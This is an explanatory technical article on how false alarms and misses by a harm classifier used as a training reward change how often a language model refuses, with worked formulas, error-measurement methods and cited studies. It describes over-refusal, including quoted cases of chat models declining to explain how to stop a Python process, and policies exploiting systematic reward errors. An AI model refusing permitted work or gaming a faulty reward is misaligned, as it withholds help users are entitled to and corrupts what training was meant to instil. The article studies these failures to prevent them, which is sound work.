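# How Errors in a Harm Classifier Used as a Reward Shape What a Trained Model Refuses

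## How a harm classifier is used to train refusals

A harm classifier is a program, today usually a language model, that assesses whether a request or an answer is harmful. Chatbot developers can use one as a runtime filter, which blocks or reroutes conversations with a finished model. They can also use one during training, when the classifier scores the model's practice answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. Refusals learned this way are stored in the model's parameters, so an operator cannot turn them off as it could a filter.

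The classifier used in training is called the *harm judge*. The model being trained is the *policy*, the usual reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the actions. A document of *content rules* defines what counts as harmful, and the harm judge sometimes makes mistakes in applying those rules. Its verdicts serve as the reward, so the policy learns from wrong verdicts just as it does from right ones.

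### The training loop

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes reinforcement learning on a language model as a short cycle. In the version behind most open reasoning models it runs like this:

1. The algorithm takes a request from a training set.
2. The policy writes several different answers to it.
3. The harm judge, often alongside other scorers, gives each answer a number, the reward.
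4. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for that request. It then changes the policy's parameters so that above-average answers become likelier and below-average ones rarer.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give the formula for the comparison in step 4. Leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

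advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely, and how strongly. Suppose the policy writes four answers, and the harm judge gives three of them a 1 and the last a 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passed answer has an advantage of +0.58 and the flagged one has an advantage of −1.73. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that request.

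A refusal becomes more likely whenever it scores above the average of its group, even if another answer scores higher. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools over several steps, includes an example. The request was harmless, and a judge compared four sampled answers in pairs and added up the wins. An answer that drew on the files the agent had been given scored 2.5. A refusal came second with 2.0, ahead of two generic answers, one of which scored 0.5. The six comparisons gave out six points in total, so the other generic answer scored 1.0 and the group average was 1.5. On that reward alone, training would make the refusal more common, although the judge was instructed to prefer helpful completion in borderline cases.

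Without a constraint, the cycle pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, however odd, and Lambert lists repeated text and sudden switches of language among the results. Most recipes therefore penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model, using a frozen copy of that model as a reference. For each answer, the algorithm compares the probabilities that the policy and the frozen copy assign to it, and this gap, averaged over the policy's answers, counts against the reward. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A coefficient, usually written β, sets the strength of the penalty. Raising β keeps the policy closer to the starting model but leaves less room to increase the reward.

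The penalty is largest where the policy gives high probability to answers that the starting model would rarely have given. A model that already declines some innocent questions about stopping programs therefore has to drift less to decline most of them than a model that never declines them. β also controls how much a single classifier error can change the odds of a refusal.

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, which Lambert attributes to longer training runs and reward functions that are harder to exploit. The second reason applies much better to arithmetic graded with an answer key than to a harm classifier. A team that uses such a recipe for safety training removes a limit on how far the model can drift from its starting point, while still training it on a reward that makes errors.

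### Three judgments that look alike

A harm classifier may judge whether a request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, or whether the response is a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents an open classifier that returns these three verdicts separately, and illustrates the need for it with the question "How to kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program. A classifier that checks only whether the response is harmful would pass both the correct answer and a refusal on the ground that the model does not assist with violence, since neither contains anything harmful.

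For classifiers that don't label refusals, the same researchers tried a shortcut, counting harmful answers as compliance and harmless ones as refusals. They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding refusals without flagging other answers. With Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, the shortcut scored 85.0 on harmful requests but only 64.1 on all requests together. GPT-4, which they asked directly about refusal, scored 98.1 on the full set. The shortcut fails on harmless requests because a good answer and a refusal are both harmless.

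People also find some of these questions harder than others. Rao and colleagues had three annotators label each of 1,725 request-answer pairs, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 on whether the answer was a refusal, 0.55 on whether the request was harmful and 0.50 on whether the answer was harmful. The correct label is therefore least settled for harm, which matters most in safety training.

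Some answers refuse only in part. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) sort answers to *XSTest*, a set of test questions for unnecessary refusals, into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. An answer that only suggests some other activity counts as a full refusal. An answer that calls killing time at the airport unsafe but then lists ways to pass the time there counts as a partial refusal.

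The effect of a classifier error depends on which verdict the reward uses. One design uses the harm of the answer. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team describes a reward of 1 if its classifier finds both the policy's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A refusal normally earns the full point under such a reward, whatever the request was. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another classifier of this family, applies a fixed rule that changes the verdict on the answer to "safe" whenever the classifier detects a refusal. If the classifier wrongly flags the helpful answer about Python processes, that answer gets 0 while a refusal still earns the point. Even with a perfect classifier, the two would tie, so the reward would not favor the helpful answer. The Qwen team recognized this risk and also tested a second reward, which adds a score for helpfulness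 and marks refusals down.

The other design chooses which behavior to reward based on whether the request is harmful. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this design to agents that use tools. When a request is labelled malicious, the reward requires a clear refusal, which a separate refusal classifier detects. Wrongly labelling a harmless request malicious does more damage in this design, because training then rewards the model for refusing and punishes it for answering.

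### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

The content rules either allow or forbid each request, and the trained policy either answers it or declines. Röttger and colleagues provide a convenient pair of examples because they made most of their forbidden questions by slightly editing harmless ones.

| Request | Policy answers | Policy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed: how to kill a Python process | Correct answer | Over-refusal |
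| Forbidden: how to kill a person | Under-refusal | Correct refusal |

Over-refusal and under-refusal are errors of the trained policy. The harm judge makes two kinds of error of its own during training. A *false alarm* is a verdict of "harmful" on something the content rules allow, such as instructions for stopping a Python process. A *miss* is a verdict of "harmless" on something the rules forbid, such as workable instructions for killing a person. False alarms often produce over-refusal and misses often produce under-refusal, but the match is loose, so inferring the cause of a refusal from the refusal alone can be misleading.

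Lambert reproduces two real over-refusals of this sort. In one, a chat model asked how to kill a Linux process declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". In the other, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 apologized and would not explain how to stop all the Python processes on a server. Lambert adds that training was not the only cause of either refusal. Deployment settings also contributed, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Training can also produce over-refusal without a single false alarm, through the tie between refusing and answering or through overgeneralization. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals they found to excessive sensitivity to particular words, which a policy could learn from correct verdicts on requests about killing people. Conversely, a rare false alarm may have no visible effect if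 most verdicts on similar answers are right.

A model's under-refusals and over-refusals need to be reported together. A model that refused every request would never under-refuse, but Röttger and colleagues note that it would be perfectly harmless and completely useless.

### A trap in the literature: "false positive"

Much of the best evidence on errors in judging answers comes from research on noisy rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a checker decides whether a solution is correct. In that research, "positive" means that the answer earns the reward. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an incorrect solution that the checker accepts a false positive and a correct one that it rejects a false negative. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) and Gupta and Joshi use the terms the same way. For a harm classifier, "positive" means harmful, and an answer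 judged harmful loses the reward. An answer that wrongly earns the reward is therefore a false positive in that research but a false negative for a harm classifier, and the terms are likewise reversed for an answer that wrongly loses it.

| What happens | Term for a harm judge | In papers on harm classifiers | In papers on reward noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| An allowed answer loses its reward | False alarm | False positive | False negative |
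| A forbidden answer earns a reward | Miss | False negative | False positive |

Gupta and Joshi write ρ⁺ for the share of incorrect answers that the checker rewards and ρ⁻ for the share of correct answers that it rejects. For a harm judge, ρ⁺ is the miss rate and ρ⁻ is the false-alarm rate.

Egashira and colleagues found that when errors were systematic, meaning tied to some recurring feature of the text, false negatives only slowed training, while false positives could stall it or ruin the policy. The false positives in that experiment correspond to a harm classifier's misses, so someone who carried the terms over unchanged would look for false alarms instead of the type of error that was more dangerous there.

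The table applies to a judge that reads answers and rewards harmless ones. But when a verdict on the request determines whether refusing or answering earns the reward, one false alarm causes both reward errors. It withholds the reward from a correct answer, which is a false negative in the reward-noise sense, and rewards a wrong refusal, which is a false positive. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it, and a language model can produce refusals very easily. The warnings about false positives therefore also apply to false alarms under this kind of reward.

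### How the judge's place in training changed

At first, developers trained a preference model on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers and used it to supply the reward. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report that an earlier Anthropic assistant often refused controversial questions and could get stuck in evasive replies, which they trace to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful inputs. They replaced the human labels for harm with a language model's choices between two answers, guided by a short list of written principles, and trained a preference model on those choices. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judging model to decide what harm is. They wrote detailed rules about content and about how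 to respond to each category of request, then broke these into small yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer refuses, complies or criticizes the user. A grader model's probability of "yes" to each question went directly into the reward, and in their tests this produced fewer over-refusals than training on human feedback. By 2025, the Qwen team was using a general-purpose moderation classifier directly as a reward.

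The verdicts of the rule-based grader and the moderation classifier go directly into the reward, with no preference model in between. This avoids the loss of detail that Mu and colleagues feared when a preference model has to learn the rules, but it makes the reward's accuracy depend on how accurately a single model applies them. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models on a separate set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with separate rewards. To earn them, the policy has to reason about safety, conclude that the request is not malicious, and answer it. The judging model's guidance already identifies the request as harmless, so the result depends less on whether the judge can recognize a harmless request and more on whether whoever assembled the set labelled it correctly.

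## Measuring the judge's errors before training

A team can estimate how often its harm judge errs before training by having people and the judge label the same answers, then counting the disagreements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this design for language-model judges in general. Most of the effort goes into deciding which labels are correct and finding answers like those the judge will score during training.

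### Fixing the content rules first

The judge makes an error when its verdict contradicts the content rules. If the rules don't state whether the policy may describe a poisoning for a crime novelist, nobody can call the verdict on such an answer right or wrong. Comparisons of *guards*, the usual name for ready-made harm classifiers, show how much measured error depends on the rules. The F1 scores below come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

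| Guard | Aegis requests | OpenAI moderation requests | SafeRLHF answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 89.4 | 72.1 | 64.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.5 | 79.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67.8 | 73.5 | 42.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.3 | 82.1 | 44.2 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 81.4 | 81.0 | 57.6 |

WildGuard beats Llama Guard 3 by 18 points on the Aegis requests but trails it by 7 on OpenAI's requests. Scores on the SafeRLHF answers range from 42.5 to 70.5 across all the guards in the report, including Qwen's own. The Qwen team attributes the reversals mainly to differences in labeling rules. Aegis has stricter labels than OpenAI's set, so a guard that suits one will flag too much or too little on the other. Results from Qwen's 8B guard support this explanation. The guard has a middle verdict, "controversial". Counting that verdict as safe instead of unsafe lowers the guard's score on Aegis from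 91.4 to 76.0 and raises its score on OpenAI's set from 68.8 to 81.3.

Guards' scores still vary widely. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a dozen guards on nine public test sets and averaged each guard's scores, weighted by test set size. The averages ranged from 65.5 to 83.7 on requests and from 64.4 to 81.7 on answers. All but one of the guards that detect refusals scored between 86 and 91 on that task, where content rules matter much less.

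Some of the spread must still be error, but a score against someone else's labels can't separate error from differences in rules. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, acknowledges this problem in its own comparison. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have categories for privacy, intellectual property, elections and specialized advice that the Polish test set lacks. When either guard flags a text under one of these categories, the test records a false positive, even if the guard applied its own rules correctly.

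If a team building a reward has content rules that allow advice about elections and the guard flags it, the team should count a false alarm, whatever the guard's designers intended. The team can also choose a judge that takes written rules as an input. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents one, tests it on 500 examples that comply with the supplied rules and 500 that violate them, and reports separate error rates for the two groups.

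### Sampling answers from the policy itself

The test answers should come from the model that the team is about to train, because a judge's accuracy depends on whose answers it reads. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with judges that marked exam answers as correct or incorrect. The measure was Youden's J, which for a harm judge is

J = 1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate

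J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmless answers as often as harmful ones, since its verdicts then carry no information. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.53 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In mathematics, the same judge scored 0.67 and 0.64, respectively. A team that measured the judge only on Qwen's biology answers would greatly overestimate how well it would judge Gemma's during training.

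Those judges assessed correctness, but harm judges are also sensitive to the source of an answer. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of the answers could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Training also changes a policy's style, so a measurement on the starting model can go out of date. The team should repeat it on answers from later stages of the run.

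Labels on requests cannot replace labels on answers. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open models answer about 6,000 requests. About 53% of the requests were labelled malicious, but only 509, or 8.5% of all requests, drew a harmful answer from any model, and only 18 drew one from all seven. The request and answer labels matched in 50.46% of cases, barely better than chance (kappa 0.06). Most of the mismatch comes from malicious requests that the models handled safely. Part of it comes from definitions, since two of the four sources used "malicious" for attempts to override a model's instructions.

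Only 3.66% of the 41,944 answers in the same data were harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 37 harmful answers, too few to measure the judge's miss rate well. A team can get more harmful answers by sampling extra answers to forbidden requests. It can also draw equal numbers of answers the judge flagged and answers it passed, but it then has to correct the resulting rates, as a later worked example shows.

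### Having several people label each answer

Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same 1,050 answers. They agreed on 92.57% of them, with a kappa of 0.66, but one called 161 answers harmful and the other 103. These figures imply that both people called 93 answers harmful, only 54% of the 171 that at least one of them called harmful. The overall agreement was high mostly because there were many answers that both called harmless.

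The researchers also ran a language-model judge on these answers. Its error rates against each person's labels can be calculated from how often the two agreed and how many answers each labeled harmful.

| Labels taken as correct | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 25 of 889 (2.8%) | 23 of 161 (14.3%) |
| Second annotator | 69 of 947 (7.3%) | 9 of 103 (8.7%) |

The judge gave the same verdicts in both rows, but its false-alarm rate is more than twice as high when measured against the second annotator's labels, and its miss rate is lower. A team with a single annotator would have obtained only one of these rows, with no sign that the other was possible.

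Disagreement grows on harder material:

- *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on 225 requests from a collection built around the mistakes of a strong guard. The annotators agreed most on the clear cases.
- *DisaBench* (2026), on harms to disabled people, reports an average kappa of 0.31 on whether an answer was harmful. Annotators disputed 143 of 525 answers. Agreement was among the highest for physical harm, and almost at chance, 0.09, for answers that might express pity.
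- Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. Ratings differed most for requests of middling to fairly high harm. One contested request asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

How a team should handle a disagreement depends on its cause. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguished three causes and looked for them in a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. They fitted a simple set of rules to each person's ratings and compared it with rules fitted to expert labels.

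Some annotators had apparently misread the task. They marked a harmless answer as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although they were instructed to judge only the answer. Clearer instructions can fix that. Others marked an answer as unsafe because it changed the subject instead of refusing, or because it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't cover these cases, so the rules need to be amended. The third cause of disagreement is a difference in values. Rewording the instructions can't remove it, so someone has to decide which view the content rules will follow. A majority vote turns all these disagreements into labels without showing why people differed. The method infers people's reasons from their ratings, however, so a team should confirm an apparent misreading with the annotators before discarding their labels.

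In a workable routine, at least two people label every answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. They then discuss each disagreement and record whether it came from a labeling mistake or a gap in the rules. When the rules change, they relabel the affected answers. Some answers will stay disputed, so the team should report the judge's error rates with and without them.

Labels from more language models will not settle such disputes. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label answers about drugs and weapons, and pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the answers.

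### The trouble with borrowed labels

Labelling every answer twice is expensive, and public datasets already offer thousands of labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of such datasets against written rules from OpenAI and the industry consortium MLCommons. Three people reviewed content that the dataset labelled harmless but a guard had flagged, and they changed a label only if all three agreed. The reported flip rates were 14.67% for the dataset BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat. The audit looked only for harmful content labelled harmless, so it could not find harmless content labelled harmful.

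Preference data, which records people's choices between two answers, is worse for this purpose. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check whether the preferred answers in two widely used safety datasets were safe and the rejected ones unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. They kept only the pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which were 10,931 of 92,840 (11.8%). When they compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with people's on other answers, it erred mainly by labeling harmful answers safe. If it made the same error here, 82.2% is too low and 87.2% is too high.

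The two datasets had errors for different reasons. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answer is meant to be the safer of the two, but when both are harmful, it is harmful too. One user asked how to hide a license plate to steal fuel. The preferred answer suggested a place to put the plate, while the rejected answer only asked whether anything would help, so the rejected answer was safer. In HH-RLHF, the researchers found that answers were rejected for being less helpful, not less safe. When a user asked for a senator's home address, the preferred answer began to comply and the rejected one refused.

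Even perfectly accurate comparisons could not tell a judge where harm begins. The usual model of preferences gives answer A, with score a, and answer B, with score b, this relation:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine the score at which an answer becomes safe. A reward that separates permitted answers from forbidden ones needs labels on individual answers.

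The same confusion can spoil a test of the judge. Suppose a team assumes that the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are safe. If GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were right, a perfect judge would flag 82.2% of those answers as harmful. The team would count these correct flags as false alarms and might reject the judge.

Labels on individual answers can also carry unwanted patterns. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that some guard training data almost always pairs refusal wording with the label "unharmful". A guard trained on such data may therefore take the wording itself as evidence of safety.

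### Counting false alarms and misses separately

With labels in hand, the team divides the false alarms by the number of allowed answers, and the misses by the number of forbidden ones. A single accuracy figure can hide either rate. *Jev-Guard* (2026), which presents a guard for AI agents, reports these results from an earlier test:

| Area | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 85.20% | 54.31% | 1.76% |
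| Cybersecurity | 93.77% | 3.19% | 21.17% |

The guard reached 85% accuracy on content even though it flagged more than half of the safe examples, because only about a quarter of the examples were safe, judging by the figures. In cybersecurity, about five in six examples were safe, so missing 21% of the harmful ones barely lowered accuracy. Used as rewards, the two sets of verdicts would push a policy in opposite directions.

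F1 has the same weakness. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, a judge that misses a third of the harmful ones and flags none of the harmless ones scores 80, the same as a judge that catches every harmful answer and flags half of the harmless ones.

A team also can't assume which kind of error its judge makes more often. Kumar and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on answers, 100 "unsafe" and 100 "safe". People overturned 1 of the "unsafe" verdicts and 13 of the "safe" ones. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports the reverse pattern for its automated judge. Three annotators overturned 5, 7 and 15 of the judge's 76 "unsafe" verdicts, but only 0, 1 and 3 of its 76 "safe" ones.

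Using a more capable model doesn't guarantee a more accurate judge either. In Kumar and colleagues' check of 200 answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with people 91% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5, from a more capable line of models, agreed 82% of the time.

Their check also shows why sampling by verdict needs a correction. GPT-4o-mini missed 13 of the 112 harmful answers in the sample, or 12%, but the researchers had chosen to sample equal numbers of flagged and passed answers. Suppose the judge passes 90% of a policy's answers, and people would overturn the same share of each type of verdict. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 100, of which 99 are harmful, and passes 900, of which 117 are harmful. It has missed 117 of 216 harmful answers, or 54%. The team therefore has to weight each group by its share of the policy's answers before computing the rates.

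Once it knows both rates, a team can also correct the judge's own count of harmful answers. Fiedler gives the standard formula, which for a harm judge is

true harmful share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / J

A judge with the error rates in the first row of the annotator table, 2.8% and 14.3%, has a J of 0.83. If it flags 5% of a policy's answers, the corrected share is about 2.7%. The formula divides by J, so when J is near zero, small mistakes in the measured rates become large mistakes in the corrected share.

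### Breaking the rates down

A judge's average error rate across all topics can hide a topic where the judge is nearly useless. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same requests and asked them to label each one safe, unsafe or *dual-use*, meaning that an answer could serve legitimate or harmful ends. For requests about violence, self-harm and crime, the models labeled between 0% and 7% of them safe. For requests for regulated advice, such as financial advice, or for automated decisions about people, the share ranged from 12.7% with Gemma 3 to 80.9% with Llama 3.3.

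The judges also disagreed about answers to the second group. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of them unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. That rule is reasonable for some products but would be very bad for a financial assistant. If the content rules don't specify whether the model may give this advice, the choice of judge will determine whether the trained model gives it.

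A judge's errors can depend on language as much as on topic. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard scores 93.9 on the English requests in a multilingual test set and 17.3 on the Arabic ones. A mismatch between WildGuard's rules and the test's labels should have lowered the English score too, so most of the drop must come from how WildGuard handles Arabic. People also find some of this labelling difficult. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages and cultures, reports that annotators agreed less on answers than on requests, and least on its middle category, "sensitive".

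An easy first test is to translate a set of answers and check whether the judge's verdicts change. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did this with five languages besides English. Haiku's safety verdicts matched across languages 80% of the time on advice and automated decisions, compared with 94% on the more overt harms. But an inaccurate judge can also pass this test. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the advice answers matched 100% of the time, which would also happen if a judge gave every answer the same verdict.

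The third breakdown is by how close a case is to the boundary between allowed and forbidden. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives false-alarm rates for Llama Guard 3 on five collections of mathematics, programming, science questions and general instructions. The rates average 0.06% on requests and 0.07% on answers. They show that the guard rarely flags ordinary work, but reveal almost nothing about how it treats a nurse's question about overdoses. To measure that, a team needs harmless answers that resemble forbidden ones. It can produce them by editing forbidden requests until the rules just allow them, which reverses the method of Röttger and colleagues, who edited harmless questions into forbidden ones.

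A judge's overall false-alarm rate depends heavily on what share of the test answers are borderline. Suppose a judge raises false alarms on 0.1% of easy answers and 20% of borderline ones. If a tenth of the test is borderline, the overall rate is 2.1%. If a fifth is, the rate for the same judge is 4.1%. Reporting separate rates for easy and borderline answers avoids this problem, and a team can later weight them to match the mix its training requests produce.

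### Attaching confidence intervals

Suppose people find 300 answers harmless and the judge flags none of them. The true false-alarm rate need not be zero. If it is p, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms is

(1 − p)^300

With p at 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. A judge with a true rate above 1% would produce a result this clean less than 5% of the time, so the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. The rule of three, a shortcut, gives the same answer. It sets the upper limit at 3/n after zero events in n trials, if n is above about 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for assessing medical treatments, recommends the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and warns against treating "none detected" as "none".

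A 1% limit on the false-alarm rate still allows the judge to wrongly withhold up to 1,000 rewards if it scores 100,000 harmless answers during training, and those errors may all fall on one topic. Breaking the test down by topic leaves little data for each one. If 300 answers are spread evenly over ten topics, finding no false alarms among the 30 answers in one topic only limits that topic's false-alarm rate to about 10%. To reach a 1% limit for every topic, the team would need 3,000 harmless answers.

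In Kumar and colleagues' check, people overturned 13 of GPT-4o-mini's 100 "safe" verdicts. The Wilson formula, a common method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 21% for the overturn rate. That is precise enough to show that the judge misses some harm, but not to compare it with a judge that misses slightly less.

These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Ten answers to the same request are not, because a word in the request may trigger the same false alarm ten times. Three hundred answers to 30 requests can therefore provide little more information than 30 independent answers. The bootstrap handles this by drawing many random samples, with replacement, from the test data and recomputing the rate each time. Fiedler resamples at the level that matches the test's design, which here means drawing whole requests with all their answers.

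An interval also does not account for uncertainty in the labels. In Mishra and colleagues' data, the 95% interval for the judge's false-alarm rate is 1.9% to 4.1% using the first annotator's labels and 5.8% to 9.1% using the second's. Labelling more answers would narrow both intervals but would not remove the difference between them.

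## How one judging error changes the odds of a refusal

How often the trained policy refuses depends on both the judge's false-alarm rate and the rest of the reward. A judge that flags 20% of harmless answers can produce a policy that refuses about half the time or one that almost never refuses, depending on what else the reward contains. The simplified model below covers a single request, which the policy can either answer or refuse. Real policies choose among countless texts, so the percentages below illustrate the mechanism and do not forecast the result of a training run.

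### The formula

Let p be the policy's probability of refusing and p₀ the starting model's. Let R be the expected reward for refusing and A the expected reward for answering, each averaged over the judge's right and wrong verdicts. Training with a KL penalty of strength β looks for the p that maximizes

p·R + (1 − p)·A − β·[p·log(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The first two terms are the average reward, and the bracket is the KL divergence from the starting model, with natural logarithms. A slight increase in p changes the average reward at the rate R − A. It changes the penalty at the rate β times the difference between log(p/(1 − p)) and its starting value. At the best p these two rates are equal, so

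log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + (R − A)/β

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of a refusal, and its logarithm is the log-odds. Training multiplies the starting odds by e^((R − A)/β).

Lambert derives the general version, in which the best policy gives each text its starting probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) states the same solution for any finite set of options, including a set of two. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

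GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the rescaling cancels out when two particular texts are compared. Their relative probability depends only on their starting probabilities and the difference between their rewards. At the optimum, the formula is therefore exact for comparing one specific refusal with one specific answer, however many other texts the policy could write.

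### A reward that checks only safety

Suppose the starting model refuses a harmless request 2% of the time and β is 0.05. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) cites 0.04 as the default β in Hugging Face's training library TRL.

The reward is 1 if the judge finds the output safe and 0 otherwise. The judge passes every refusal, so the average reward for refusing, R, is 1. It wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless answers (the false-alarm rate), so the average reward for a harmless answer, A, is 1 − f. The gap R − A is therefore f.

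| False-alarm rate | Odds of refusing multiply by | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2% |
| 5% | 2.7 | 5% |
| 20% | 55 | 53% |
| 50% | 22,026 | 99.8% |

Refusals grow much faster than the judge's errors because the gap appears in the exponent. When the judge's error rate rises fourfold, from 5% to 20%, refusals increase tenfold.

In the first row, a perfect judge gives refusing and answering the same reward, so training leaves the refusal rate unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when two outputs earn the same reward, lowering β does not change their relative probability. A model that refused this request 30% of the time before training with a perfect judge would still refuse it 30% of the time afterward. Refusing never earns less than answering under this reward, so no value of β makes refusals rarer than they were at the start.

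A larger β limits the rise in refusals. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the refusal rate is 3% with β at 0.5, 13% at 0.1, 53% at 0.05 and almost 100% at 0.01. To keep refusals at or below 5% with this judge, a team needs a β of at least 0.21. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) recommends choosing a target rate first and deriving β from it for pass/fail rewards in general. The β needed to reach a target depends heavily on the starting model. For 90% of outputs to pass, β must be about 0.23 if 10% passed at the start, and 0.45 if half did.

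A drawback of a large β is that the policy also learns less from correct verdicts. If the starting model refuses a harmful request 2% of the time and the judge misses 10% of harmful answers, training with β at 0.05 raises the refusal rate to almost 100%. With β at 0.21, training raises it to only about 59%.

### Adding a bonus for answering

If the reward includes an extra 0.3 whenever the policy answers, regardless of the judge's verdict, the expected reward for answering a harmless request becomes 1 − f + 0.3, and the gap shrinks to f − 0.3.

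| False-alarm rate | Gap | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.25 | 0.01% |
| 20% | −0.10 | 0.3% |
| 30% | 0 | 2% |
| 50% | +0.20 | 53% |

Training makes refusals more common than in the starting model when the false-alarm rate is above the bonus, and rarer when it is below. β determines how sharply the refusal rate changes on either side of the point where the two are equal, but not where that point lies.

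A policy just past the tipping point still answers most of the time because the starting model almost always answered. The policy in the example refuses half the time only when the false-alarm rate reaches 49.5%, which is 19.5 points past the tipping point. Those 19.5 points equal β × log(0.98/0.02), the reward gap needed to overcome the starting odds. If the starting model had refused 20% of the time, the policy would refuse half the time at a false-alarm rate of 37%. A starting model that is already somewhat overcautious therefore leaves much less room for judging errors.

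The tipping point depends on when the team gives the bonus and how large the bonus is relative to the penalty for a "harmful" verdict. If the team gives the bonus only when the judge passes the answer, the expected reward for answering is 1.3 × (1 − f), and the tipping point drops from 30% to 23%. If a "harmful" verdict lowered the reward by 2 points instead of 1, the bonus would have to be 0.6 to keep the tipping point at 30%.

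### What the bonus costs on harmful requests

On a request that the policy should refuse, let m be the judge's miss rate. The expected reward for answering is then m + 0.3. Refusing still earns 1, and the gap is 0.7 − m. Training makes refusals more common as long as the miss rate stays below 1 minus the bonus, here 70%. For a policy that starts by refusing such a request half the time, again with β at 0.05, the results are:

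| Miss rate | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 90% | 2% |

A harmful answer can earn more on average than a refusal only if there is a bonus and the judge misses enough harmful answers. Raising the bonus to 0.6 would let the policy tolerate false-alarm rates of up to 60% but miss rates of only up to 40%, because the two limits always add up to 100%.

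For training to push in the right direction on both kinds of request, the bonus has to satisfy

false-alarm rate < bonus < 1 − miss rate

The width of this range is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which is Youden's J. A judge with 20% false alarms and 30% misses has a J of 0.5, and any bonus between 0.2 and 0.7 works. If J is zero or negative, no bonus works. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors also multiply the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers by J.

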